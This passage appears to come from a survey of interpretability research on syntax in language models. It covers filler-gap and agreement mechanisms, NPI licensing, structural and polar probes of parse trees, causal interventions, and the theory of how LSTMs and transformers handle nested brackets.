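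Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated part of the experiment on a much smaller scale. Their model has the GPT-2 Small architecture and was trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child hears by age 12. The table gives the largest effect of each direction, measured in log-odds as in the DAS experiments described earlier.

| Direction trained on | Tested on *wh*-questions | Tested on topicalization |
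|---|---|---|
| *Wh*-questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Even the smallest of these effects changes the odds about 500-fold, so the two constructions have much in common. But each direction works best on its own construction. Topicalization was the better source, although Desai and Nair had predicted the opposite because it is very rare in speech to children. The difference disappeared in versions of the model that had received more training.

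### The heads that carry the filler

Different attention heads could write the same signal to the residual stream, so constructions that share a direction there may not use the same components. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, therefore used activation patching on individual heads and MLPs. They tested the same seven constructions with a larger vocabulary and more varied fillers, in three Pythia and two Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

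In Pythia 1B, the information follows the same route in all seven constructions:

1. At the filler, MLPs in the early layers process the word and seem to encode its syntactic role.
2. Heads 7.5 and 7.6 (heads 5 and 6 of layer 7) and head 9.2 copy this information to the verb.
3. At the verb, MLPs in later layers use it to predict what comes next.

The pattern was different for a control task, continuing "Paris is the capital of" with "France", which also requires a model to use an earlier word. The three heads are therefore not needed every time a model has to use a distant word. The larger Pythia models and both Gemma models also use a few heads for all seven constructions, but these heads are in relatively earlier layers. Pythia 1B showed the same pattern on a small set of naturally occurring sentences.

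A different head in the same model, head 7 of layer 13, carries number to the verb, but these three heads also seem to help with agreement. Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the three heads' activations by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and retested the model on BLiMP. Factors above 1 raised accuracy on filler-gap sentences or, where it was already near its maximum, left it unchanged. This included kinds of gap that they had not used to find the heads, such as a missing subject. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose too, but only in sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb. Other categories, including NPIs and quantifiers, also improved noticeably.

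Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads have a general role in tracking hierarchical structure. A less abstract possibility is that they copy several properties, including number, from earlier words to later ones. In "The guard near the doctors", some head before layer 13 copies the number of "guard" to "near", and it could be one of these three heads. Patching them in pairs of sentences that differ only in having "guard" or "guards" would show whether it is.

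This result is compatible with the agreement control of Boguraev and colleagues, in which the filler-gap direction had little effect on "is" and "are". A head copies a whole vector, so the same head can carry the filler along one direction and number along another.

### Directions that fail on new words

Kumon and Yanaka also repeated the DAS experiment, training each direction on six constructions and testing it on the seventh. They used two test sets, one with the vocabulary of the training sentences and one with entirely different words and new templates. The directions generalised poorly to the second set, which suggests that DAS had partly learned features of particular words. Activation patching gave similar results on both sets. DAS did better when applied to the output of single heads, although its effects were still smaller on the new words.

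The comparison is somewhat unfair to DAS. Activation patching takes a fresh activation from a matching sentence each time, so it learns nothing that could overfit. Its consistent results show that the same components matter for new words, but not that those components carry the same signal. DAS did poorly, but it tests the stronger claim that one fixed direction carries the signal in every sentence.

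The transfer that Boguraev and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on vocabulary. Their test sentences differed from their training sentences, but they did not strictly test on new words. An experiment without training could settle whether the two constructions share the signal as well as the head. Researchers could take the output of head 7.5 from a cleft and insert it into "I know that the man liked". If the model then predicted a full stop, the signal would be shared.

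### Negative polarity in LSTMs

Whether a context licenses an NPI depends partly on meaning. "Nobody ate cookies" implies "Nobody ate chocolate cookies", and linguists call a context downward monotone if it allows this kind of inference from a general term to a more specific one. "Everyone ate chocolate cookies" implies the more general "Everyone ate cookies", so the context is upward monotone. To a good approximation, NPIs are acceptable only in downward monotone contexts. How valid people find a general-to-specific inference in a context predicts how acceptable they find an NPI there.

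Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, looked for a similar connection in LSTMs of the same design as Gulordava's. They used nine kinds of context, each in a downward monotone version and a closely matched upward monotone one, such as "A lady rarely" and "A lady sometimes". The table shows three accuracies in percent:

- The probe column shows how well a linear probe trained on the other eight kinds could distinguish the two versions.
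- The next column shows how often the LSTMs gave the NPI a higher probability in the acceptable version.
- The last column repeats that test with LSTMs retrained on a corpus without any NPIs in that kind of context.

| Context | Probe | NPI test | NPI test after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs ("rarely") | 93 | 88 | 81 |
| Conditionals ("if") | 81 | 80 | 65 |
| Determiner negation ("no") | 97 | 93 | 89 |
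| Sentence negation ("not") | 91 | 82 | 69 |
| "Only" | 94 | 84 | 74 |
| Quantifiers ("every") | 78 | 79 | 69 |
| Embedded questions ("wonder whether") | 93 | 85 | 83 |
| Simple questions ("did the boy") | 80 | 72 | 68 |
| Superlatives ("oldest") | 66 | 76 | 72 |

The last column is the best evidence that the LSTMs learned a general category. An LSTM that had only memorised which words occur near "ever" would have no basis for accepting it after "rarely" if the two never appeared together in its training data. The retrained LSTMs still did better than chance in every context, though sometimes by much less than before.

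Jumelet and colleagues linked the probe to the LSTMs' own predictions by comparing the weights of a probe trained on all nine contexts with the output vectors of all 50,000 words in the vocabulary. When they ranked the words by similarity, 11 NPIs had a median rank of 9, where the best possible median is 6. The probe and the LSTMs' output layer therefore rely on nearly the same direction.

The probe might only have detected that an NPI was likely. To check, Jumelet and colleagues trained new LSTMs on a corpus without NPIs. A probe on these models was still 95% accurate, so the distinction does not depend on NPIs. Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether the LSTMs represent monotonicity itself, meaning which inferences are valid, or some other property that the contexts share. They also didn't intervene on the direction, so its effect on the models' predictions is untested.

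### Negative polarity in transformers

Kumon and Yanaka reached a different conclusion about transformers. They applied activation patching to eight NPI constructions, most of them similar to those in the table. Measuring the effect required a change to the usual score. After "I know who the man liked", the word "him" is ungrammatical, so it makes sense to compare it with a full stop. After "No athlete has won", both "any" and "some" are possible. They therefore compared the probability of "any" in the two contexts:

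effect = log [P(any | No …) / P(any | The …)] before patching − the same quantity after patching.

In Pythia 1B, the components important for negative polarity items (NPIs) differed between constructions. For determiner negation, as in "No student", attention moved the information in earlier layers than it did for other constructions. For conditionals and superlatives, different attention and MLP components had the largest effects at the last word. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the model has no single mechanism for NPIs, such as one based on monotonicity.

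The two studies may be compatible. Jumelet and colleagues examined the LSTM's state just before the NPI, while Kumon and Yanaka traced how information reaches that point. Several routes could lead to the same signal that an NPI is acceptable there. Researchers could test this in Pythia 1B by finding a direction at the last word of one construction, then swapping it in another construction.

The test sentences may also exaggerate the contrast between NPI licensors and fillers. In nearly all the filler-gap pairs, an article, a noun and a verb follow the filler, but the words after an NPI licensor vary much more, as in "if the guest eats" and "all of the students who showed". Some differences between NPI routes may reflect these words rather than the licensors.

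### How the two dependencies develop

*CausalGym*, the benchmark from which Boguraev and colleagues took their method, includes a case study of Pythia-1b at several points in training. Arora and colleagues used DAS to find the words and layers at which each dependency affects the prediction. In the fully trained model, information about the negation in "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" moves to "that" in the early layers, then to "has" in the middle layers, and then to "landed" in the later layers, where the model predicts "any" as the next word.

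The model learned this route from the ends inward. After 1,000 training steps, only "No" and "landed" mattered. The word "has" had become important by step 2,000, and "that" by step 3,000. The model took longer to learn the filler-gap route, tested with openings such as "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of". At step 2,000 this route included "who", the "the" after it and the final "of", but it did not include the verb "forged" until after step 10,000.

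Arora and colleagues conclude that models learn such mechanisms in discrete stages. DAS finds effects even in an untrained model, but directions from linear probes identified largely the same words as important. Kumon and Yanaka, in contrast, found that the effects of filler-gap components in Pythia 1B grew steadily during training. Both descriptions can be true, because a new word can become part of the route at a particular stage while the whole route strengthens gradually. Some consecutive saved models are also thousands of training steps apart, so a gradual change between them could look sudden.

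The model learns rare constructions more slowly. Embedded questions are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts in a corpus of English web text. For embedded questions, the effects in the residual stream were close to their final level by training step 4,000 of 143,000. For pseudo-clefts, they were still below their final level at step 10,000. Even so, the model ends up using the same heads for both constructions, which suggests that it doesn't build a separate mechanism for the rarer one.

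### Pronouns and reflexives

There is less causal evidence about pronouns. In *CausalGym*, Arora and colleagues applied the same one-direction interventions to a task in which the model must choose between "he" and "she" and to three tasks with reflexives. An intervention that turns "he" into "she" would show that the model encodes gender in a form that affects its choice of pronoun, but not how the model finds the antecedent.

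Ordinary pronouns are a poor test of syntax. "Mary left because he was tired" is grammatical if "he" refers to someone else, so a model's preference for "she" reflects what is likely rather than what grammar requires. Vig and colleagues' study of gender bias examines a similar preference, based on social stereotypes.

Reflexives are stricter than other pronouns. In "The girl near the boys hurt herself", the reflexive must match "girl", not "boys", just as a present-tense verb would. One could change "girl" to "girls" and test whether the head that carries number to the verb in Pythia-1B also carries it to the reflexive. Gender would need a separate test. In Lakretz and colleagues' Italian LSTMs, a few units stored a noun's gender for a later adjective, but nobody has shown that transformers use comparable units for reflexives. Strengthening the three filler-gap heads in Pythia-1B noticeably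 improved its accuracy on binding, the rules for which noun a pronoun can refer to, but this doesn't show whether those heads carry number or gender.

### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared many more dependencies, using all 67 sets of sentence pairs in BLiMP. For each set, they selected the 1% of residual stream coordinates, or units, whose absolute values at the last token differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When they split a set in half and searched each half separately, 63 to 95% of the selected units were the same.

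Zeroing such units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 points, largely because of drops in two of the seven models. Zeroing random units lowered it by an average of 1.68 points.

| Model | Average drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.72 |
| Phi-4-mini | 5.54 |
| Falcon3-3B | 5.28 |
| GPT2-XL | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.92 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0.76 |

Without Gemma and Mistral, the average is 3.9 points. In DeepSeek, the effects were also inconsistent across sets, so there is little reason to think the selected units matter much in that model.

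Kryvosheieva and colleagues then measured how many units different sets share, and they report that agreement stands out. BLiMP has three kinds of agreement: determiner-noun ("these keys"), subject-verb, and anaphor, which covers reflexives.

| Units compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Determiner-noun sets with one another | 68.9% |
| Subject-verb sets with one another | 40.3% |
| Anaphor sets with one another | 23.1% |
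| Different kinds of agreement | 15.3–23.2% |
| Agreement and sentences with an unsuitable noun or verb | 13.3% |
| Agreement and other syntactic sets | 5.7–8.2% |
| Expected by chance | 1% |

Many other BLiMP categories, such as quantifiers, showed little overlap even among their own sets. No unit in any model was selected for all 67 sets, which is evidence against a group of general-purpose syntax units. The researchers also tested Gemma in Russian and Chinese, where several kinds of agreement again stood out from other categories. About 10% of the Russian agreement units were also agreement units in English, compared with about 2% of the Chinese ones.

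### Computing agreement or detecting a violation

The row for unsuitable words complicates this interpretation. Kryvosheieva and colleagues identified the units in that row by replacing a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which made the meaning odd but kept the grammar correct. These units overlap with the agreement units almost as much as some kinds of agreement overlap with one another, and more than other syntactic sets do. Some agreement units may therefore respond to any word that doesn't fit, in grammar or meaning.

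The selection method favours units that respond to an error over units that store the subject's number. In "The keys are old" and "The keys is old", a unit that stores the number of "keys" has the same value until the verb, and may keep it to the end. The method selects units whose activity differs between the two sentences, so it would then miss this unit but select one that becomes active after the wrong verb. The earlier experiments found number neurons and directions using pairs of sentences that have different subjects and can both be grammatical, so the two methods could select quite different parts of a model.

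The ablation results don't settle this either, because accuracy depended on the probability of the whole sentence. A model may assign lower probabilities to the words after a wrong verb, and removing the units that detect the violation could weaken this effect. Accuracy would then drop even if the units didn't influence the choice of verb.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that grammatical processing involves more than detecting violations, and that most of their analyses are correlational. A better test would zero the same units, give the model only "The keys to the cabinet", and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". This prefix contains no violation, so if zeroing the units still lowered accuracy, they would have to contribute to choosing the verb.

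## Evidence for parse trees inside language models

Linguists explain agreement, filler-gap dependencies and many other patterns with a single structure, the parse tree of the sentence. One common kind is the dependency tree, in which every word except one depends on exactly one other word. In "The keys to the cabinet vanished", "keys" depends on the verb as its subject, "cabinet" depends on "keys", and each remaining word depends on one of the two nouns. A model with this tree could find the subject of any verb by following one link, however many nouns came in between.

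The statement that a language model has a parse tree could mean three different things:

- The tree is readable. Researchers can recover it from the model's activations.
- The model uses the tree. If researchers change the tree that the activations encode, the model's predictions change to fit the new one.
- The computation follows the tree. The model combines "the" with "cabinet", then combines the result with "keys", and so on up to the whole sentence.

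None of these guarantees the others. BERT's last layers still encode number at the subject although the model no longer uses it there, and a model could likewise encode a parse tree without using it. A model could also follow a tree's structure in its computation without storing the tree in a form a probe can find.

### The structural probe

Most of the evidence that trees are readable comes from a method that Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced. It treats a tree as a set of distances, where the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The keys to the cabinet vanished", "keys" is four words away from "vanished" but only one step away in the tree. "Cabinet" is right next to "vanished" but two steps away. (The annotation scheme that Hewitt and Manning used counts the preposition as a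 further step, which makes it three.)

Let **h**ᵢ be the model's vector for word *i*. The probe is a matrix *B*, which Hewitt and Manning trained on sentences with hand-made trees so that

|*B*(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ)|² ≈ tree distance between words *i* and *j*.

Training adjusts only *B*, not the language model. The same *B* has to work for every pair of words in every sentence.

Squared distances can represent any tree. Suppose *B* puts "vanished" at (0, 0), "keys" at (1, 0) and "cabinet" at (1, 1). The squared distance from "vanished" is 1 for "keys" and 1² + 1² = 2 for "cabinet", as in the tree. If every link is one unit long and perpendicular to all the others, the squared distance between any two words equals the number of links between them. Ordinary distances can't represent a tree in which three or more words attach to one verb, because each word would have to lie directly opposite all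 the others. Hewitt and Manning's own reason for using squared distances was that they worked better in practice.

To turn predicted distances into a tree, the researchers link the closest pairs of words first and skip any link that would close a loop, until all the words are connected. A second probe uses the squared length of *B***h**ᵢ to predict a word's depth, the number of steps from the top of the tree to the word. The table gives the percentage of links that the first probe recovered, ignoring their direction, and the percentage of sentences in which the second probe found the top word. ELMo is a language model built from LSTMs.

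| Vectors | Links recovered | Top word found |
|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| The same, passed through an untrained LSTM | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

The first row shows that nearly half of all links join neighbouring words. The probe recovers a far larger share of links from BERT-large, and it needs only about 64 to 128 of the model's 1,024 dimensions.

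### Whether the probe does its own parsing

The probe learns from correct trees, so it might learn to parse sentences itself rather than find a tree the model has built. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this problem in probes generally. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "keys" might always be 7 and "cabinet" always 3. A probe can only memorise these labels. If it does well on both the real task and the control task, it may score well on the real one because of its own capacity.

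The structural probe is less open to this objection because it is only a linear map and takes two vectors at a time, without the words between them. The untrained LSTM provides a further check, since its vectors mix information from the whole sentence but reflect no language learning. If the probe could parse from any informative vectors, it should do about as well on these as on ELMo's, but its share of recovered links is 17 percentage points lower.

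A weaker version of the objection remains. Trained vectors also contain more information about parts of speech and which words tend to go together. A probe could get many links right by connecting each article to a nearby noun and each noun to a nearby verb, even if the vectors didn't encode a tree for that particular sentence.

### The type and direction of a link

"The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same tree distances, because both nouns are one step from the verb. The structural probe therefore doesn't show who chases whom. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) added this information with a polar probe. The distance between two words still shows whether they are linked, and the direction from one to the other shows the type of link.

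For two links with difference vectors **s** and **s′**, training brings the cosine of the angle between *B***s** and *B***s′** towards 1 if the links have the same type and towards 0 if they don't. Subject links therefore all point in the same direction, perpendicular to that of object links. To label a new link, the probe compares its direction with the average direction of each type. The sign of the cosine shows which of the two words depends on the other.

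No *B* can satisfy both goals exactly. In "The keys to the cabinet", the two articles are three steps apart in the parse tree. If every article link were the same vector **d**, and the link from "keys" to "cabinet" were **n**, the articles would differ by (**n** + **d**) − **d** = **n**, so their squared distance would be 1 instead of 3. In practice, though, the polar probe recovers about as many links as the structural probe.

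Diego-Simón and colleagues tested BERT-large and two decoder models, which predict each word from the words before it. They counted a link as correct only if its type and direction were also right. All three models scored highest at layer 16, with 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama 2 7B and 60.6% for Mistral 7B. BERT's advantage may come from using the words on both sides. In a decoder model, the vector for "keys" cannot contain information from "vanished", which comes later in the sentence.

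Diego-Simón and colleagues also measured how well the angle between two links predicts whether they have the same type, using AUC (0.5 is guessing). The polar probe reached 0.95, while the same probe on a model with random weights reached 0.50, which is again evidence that the score does not come from the probe alone. However, the models' raw activations gave 0.80 without any probe. The researchers attribute this to the clustering of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, so part of the polar probe's score may not require a tree either.

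### The probes on agreement sentences

If a model uses the tree that these probes read, the tree should be correct for the sentences in agreement tests. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, using 80,000 template sentences and the same three models.

In the decoder models, the tree was often wrong when a single prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet", and most of the trees were wrong. Since a tree has a fixed number of links, the extra link replaced another, usually the one between the preposition and its noun. Distance alone also lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link, which fell by about 40 percentage points when adverbs put the verb three words from its subject.

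The probe did worse on sentences whose two nouns had the same number, whereas in agreement tests most errors occur when the other noun differs in number from the subject. The likely reason is that the probe's tree is read from the model after the verb has appeared. A plural verb helps identify the subject if only one noun is plural, but not if both are. The link that the probe finds between subject and verb may therefore come partly from matching the verb to a noun, rather than from the information the model used to choose the verb.

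Current models usually choose the right verb form when one prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb. Either they rely on something other than the tree the probe recovers, or the probe recovers their tree inaccurately. Diego-Simón and colleagues give two reasons to suspect the probe. Most links in its training sentences join adjacent words, which biases it towards short links, and because the probe is linear, it would distort a tree that the model encodes nonlinearly.

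BERT-large gave better results on these sentences. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's account of the method, shows the trees for four sentences with a growing number of plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The subject and verb stayed close in all of the trees, and mostly did even when the verb had the wrong number. The trees contained other mistakes, such as linking "the" to a verb, and four examples are too few to show how general the result is.

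The evidence is mixed on whether probes rely on word associations. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the probability the model gave to the linked words hardly affected whether the probe found the link, so the trees don't depend on predictable wording. But they also cite Maudslay and Cotterell, whose probes failed to generalise to sentences with made-up words. Made-up words are a harder test because an improbable real word still has a familiar part of speech and other words it often appears with.

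### Readable trees and grammatical skill

If a model relies on its parse tree, it should do better on grammar tests when the tree is clearer. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compares the accuracy of three kinds of syntax probe with models' scores on targeted syntactic tests, and concludes that the probes do not explain the scores. A better model may have both clearer trees and higher scores because its vectors contain more information of every kind, so the study also trains a control probe to predict how similar two words with the same part of speech are in an older set of word vectors. This task measures the general quality of the model's vectors independently of the tree.

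*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) adds a component that supplies parse trees to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Afterwards, a structural probe recovered more parse-tree links, mainly in the lower and upper layers, and the models scored higher on BLiMP and on a test of sentence acceptability. But a model that receives trees as input will naturally have more readable trees, and its scores could have improved for another reason. To show that the more readable trees explain the higher scores, the researchers would have to remove the added tree information from the activations and check whether the scores fell again.

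A different kind of decoder test suggests that word order can matter more than the parse tree. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied the vector at the full stop in seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS 20B. They first trained a small transformer to reconstruct the whole sentence from that vector. It reconstructed every simple sentence correctly, such as "The spy helped the poet", and usually reproduced more than half of the complex sentences word for word.

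They then tried to imitate the vector with a formula. Each word has a vector **f**, each role in the sentence has a vector **r**, and the imitation is

*W*(**f**₁ ⊗ **r**₁ + **f**₂ ⊗ **r**₂ + …) + **b**,

where ⊗ multiplies every coordinate of one vector by every coordinate of the other, and *W* and **b** are learned. A role can be a word's position, counted from both ends of the sentence, or its place in the tree, given by the types of the links between it and the top word. For complex sentences, positions gave a consistently good imitation and tree roles a much worse one.

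McCoy and colleagues conclude that the vector at the full stop mainly encodes word order. This shows that a vector can preserve enough information to rebuild a complex sentence without organising it as a tree. The models may still have trees, because a model chooses every verb before it reaches the full stop, and the information it needs for that may be in other vectors.

### Attention heads that match relations

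Attention could also reveal parse trees, since a head that attends from each verb to its subject would in effect mark one link in the tree. Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that some BERT heads specialise in a particular relation, such as verb to object, but that no single head covers the whole tree.

Such a result needs a baseline, because a head that always attends to the previous word will often attend to the subject by accident. For GPT-2 Small, Ryu and Lewis (2021) used the baseline of always guessing the word just before the verb. According to Timkey and Linzen, a head qualified if its largest attention weight at a verb fell on the subject at least 10% more often than this guess was correct. Four of the model's 144 heads qualified.

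Those are the four heads that Timkey and Linzen redirected to another noun. The effect was distinguishable from that of redirecting random heads on only one of their two measures. Part of the tree can therefore be read from these heads, but the evidence that GPT-2 uses them is weak. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the heads may have mattered more earlier in training. GPT-2's intermediate versions are not public, so nobody can check this in GPT-2 itself.

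### Changing the tree inside the model

To show that a model uses a parse tree, researchers have to change the model's representation of the tree and predict what the model will do. Ravfogel and colleagues did this in 2021 for one part of the tree, the boundary of a relative clause. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", the verb "is" lies outside the clause and agrees with "author". If BERT wrongly treated that position as part of the clause, it should predict a verb that agrees with "teachers" instead.

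"Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement Prediction" (Ravfogel et al., 2021) masks the main verb of a sentence and uses nullspace projection to find the directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. It then moves the model's vector at the masked verb along these directions. If the model uses this information for agreement, moving the vector towards "inside" should cause more agreement errors, and moving it towards "outside" should cause fewer. The errors change as predicted, and directions from one type of relative clause also partly work for others.

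This is evidence that the model uses structural information, because changing that information affected agreement. But the effect was limited to at most 35 percentage points, and Hao and Linzen conclude from its size that such interventions influence the model's behaviour but that other representations ultimately determine it. The clause boundary is also only one feature of the parse tree. A model could represent it by marking words after "that" as belonging to a clause, without representing the rest of the tree.

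Tucker and colleagues (2021) altered a whole tree at once. They used a probe that reads a tree from BERT's vectors. For sentences with two possible trees, they adjusted the vectors step by step until the probe read the other tree, then ran the rest of BERT on the adjusted vectors. If BERT uses the tree, its prediction for a hidden word should shift towards words that fit the new tree. Some of the BERT-based models they tested showed this shift, which suggests that those models use something like tree distance.

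Many changes to a vector can alter the tree that a probe decodes. Some may also disturb the model in ways unrelated to syntax, and the probe can't detect this disturbance. A shift in the model's predictions towards words that fit the new tree is hard to explain as damage, so the direction of the shift matters more than its size. If the predictions don't change, the model may still use a tree that it stores in several places or in directions that the probe doesn't decode.

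Both experiments used BERT, which takes the whole sentence as input. A decoder model has to choose the verb after "The keys to the cabinet", when the tree is still incomplete. To do this, it needs what linguists call a parse state, a record of which words already have a place in the tree and which don't yet. Here "cabinet" is already attached to "keys", but "keys" still needs a verb to attach to. A left-to-right parser keeps the unattached words in a stack and updates it at every word.

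Eisape and colleagues (2022) trained probes to read such states from decoder models. For ambiguous sentence openings, the state that a probe found predicted which continuation the model preferred. When the researchers changed the model's vectors to encode a different state, its next-word predictions changed accordingly. This study comes closest, among the work on readable trees, to what agreement requires, because it examines the information available just before the model predicts a word and includes an intervention.

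McCoy and colleagues report a similar intervention, in which they took a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and changed the role of "clever" from adjective of the subject to adjective of the object. The model then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", so it uses the link between a word and its role. But the edit changes both the word's position and its place in the tree, so this experiment alone cannot show whether the model relies on position or tree structure.

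None of these experiments changes only which noun is the subject. A direct test for agreement would give a decoder model "The keys to the cabinet" and alter its parse state so that "cabinet" is the noun that needs a verb, without changing the number of either noun. If the model then gave "is" a higher probability than "are", it would be using the tree to predict the verb. Researchers could also check whether the attention head that carries number to the last word copies it from "cabinet" after the change.

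### Computation that follows a tree

A model can store and use a tree without computing in the order the tree implies. A parser in the strict sense builds small phrases first and then combines them into larger ones. *Derivational Probing* (2025) looks for this order by tracking how each part of the tree, from small groups of words to the whole sentence, develops across layers. Bottom-up construction predicts that small phrases become readable in lower layers than the links that join them. But this pattern would only show what a probe can read, and it could arise because links inside small phrases are mostly short, which makes them easier for probes to find.

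The tree projections of Murty and colleagues (2022) test the computation more directly and require no probe. In a strictly tree-shaped computation, the vector for "the cabinet" depends only on those two words until the model combines it with the next larger phrase. The method checks how nearly this holds:

1. Compute the vector for a group of words in the full sentence.
2. Compute it again while blocking attention between the group and the rest of the sentence in the lower layers.
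3. Measure the distance between the two results. A small distance means that the model processes the group largely on its own.
4. Add up these distances for all the groups in a possible tree, and find the tree with the lowest total.

Suppose that blocking attention changes the vector for "the cabinet" by 0.1 and the vector for "cabinet vanished" by 0.9. Trees that contain the phrase "the cabinet" then get a lower total. The method also compares the best tree with random trees. If the best tree is hardly better than the random ones, the computation isn't tree-like, even though the method still produces a tree.

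Murty and colleagues applied this to transformers trained on three specific tasks. The models became more tree-like during training, and in some cases their trees matched those of a supervised parser, although the models were never trained on parse trees. More tree-like models also did better on new combinations of familiar parts. These results do concern the shape of the computation, but they don't come from general language models, and the link with better performance is a correlation.

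The method doesn't work unchanged on a decoder model. Words in such a model receive no information from later words, so blocking attention from outside a group has no effect if the group starts the sentence. The distance is zero for "The keys", "The keys to" and every longer group that begins with the first word. A tree made only of these groups would always have the lowest total, even in a model with no knowledge of syntax. A fair version would have to compare only groups that start at the same position, such as "the cabinet" and "the cabinet vanished".

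## How transformers process nested brackets and context-free grammars

Nobody knows exactly what procedure a language model should follow to match English verbs with their subjects, so it is hard to know what to look for in its activations. Artificial languages avoid this problem because researchers write the rules themselves and know at least one correct algorithm. They can compute what information a model needs to store after every symbol, then test whether a trained model does so and uses that information.

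### The Dyck language

The most widely used artificial language of this type is the Dyck language, which consists of correctly nested brackets. For example, "( [ ] )" is correctly nested, but "( [ ) ]" is not. Dyck-(*k*, *m*) has *k* types of bracket and allows at most *m* unclosed brackets at a time.

A program can process such a string with a stack, a list that changes only at one end. Each opening bracket goes onto the end of the list, and each closing bracket removes the last entry, which must be of the same type. The depth is the number of entries. For "( [ ] )" with *m* = 3, the steps are:

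| Symbol | Stack afterwards | Depth | What can come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | 1 | Any opening bracket, or ) |
| [ | ( [ | 2 | Any opening bracket, or ] |
| ( | ( [ ( | 3 | Only ) |
| ) | ( [ | 2 | Any opening bracket, or ] |
| ] | ( | 1 | Any opening bracket, or ) |
| ) | Empty | 0 | Any opening bracket, or the end |

The stack contains all the information a model needs about the earlier symbols. With *k* = 2 and *m* = 3, there is one empty stack, two stacks of depth 1, four of depth 2 and eight of depth 3. That makes 15 possible stacks, so four bits of memory are enough.

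Subjects and verbs can nest like brackets. If "(" stands for a singular subject, "[" for a plural one and the closing brackets for their verbs, "The boys that the father watches know" becomes "[()]". Dyck languages also represent the much larger class of languages with context-free grammars, in which each rule replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols, whatever surrounds it, as in "sentence → noun phrase + verb phrase". Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that every such language can be derived from a Dyck language by filtering its strings with a finite-state rule and then rewriting the symbols.

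### Memory in recurrent networks

The simplest recurrent network for Dyck-(*k*, *m*) has a separate unit for every possible stack. With 100,000 bracket types and a depth of 3, it would need about 10²⁰ units. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, proved that an LSTM can manage with

3*m*⌈log₂ *k*⌉ − *m*

units, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For the same example, this is 3 × 3 × 17 − 3 = 150. They also proved that no recurrent model can do much better. It has to distinguish *k*ᵐ full stacks, so if it has *d* units of *p* bits each, *dp* must be at least *m* log₂ *k*.

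Their LSTM divides its memory cells into *m* slots, one for each level of nesting, and controls them with its gates:

- At an opening bracket, the input gate opens only in the first free slot, and the LSTM stores the bracket's type there. The forget gates stay at 1, so the other slots keep their contents.
- At a closing bracket, the forget gate drops to 0 in the last filled slot and erases it.
- The output gate passes on only the last filled slot, which holds the type of the next bracket to close.

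Unit 815 of the Italian LSTM resembles a stack with a single slot. According to the formula, storing singular or plural at two levels of nesting requires only 3 × 2 × 1 − 2 = 4 units, so the architecture doesn't explain why that LSTM can't store the grammatical number of two subjects at once.

LSTMs can also learn to use several levels. Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs of the size given by their formula, with 2 to 128 bracket types and a maximum depth of 3 or 5. After 20 million training symbols, the average error on closing brackets was below 0.01%, even in strings up to twice as long as any in training. For the largest languages, the training data contained only a small fraction of the possible stacks, so the LSTMs can't have memorised each one. The Italian LSTM probably did worse because ordinary text rarely requires a second slot.

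### What attention cannot do in long strings

A transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads faces a different limit. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proved two results about brackets nested to unlimited depth.

In a transformer with hard attention, each head copies only from the position with the highest score. Hahn showed that fixing a small share of the input symbols can make every head attend to them, so that the output depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. Suppose the first fifth of a string consists of opening brackets and the last fifth of closing brackets. The middle determines whether the string is balanced, but most of it no longer affects the output. Such a transformer therefore can't recognise balanced strings of every length, even with one type of bracket.

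Real transformers use soft attention, which spreads its weight over all positions. If every attention score lies between −*B* and *B*, no position among *n* can receive a weight above e²ᴮ/*n*. With *B* = 3, the limit is about 403/*n*, which doesn't restrict attention in a short sentence but caps each weight at 1% in a string of 40,300 symbols. Changing one early bracket from "(" to "[" therefore barely changes the final vector of a very long string, although the correct prediction may change from ")" to "]". If the rest of the model is smooth, meaning that small input changes cause only small output changes, its predictions remain measurably worse than perfect ones.

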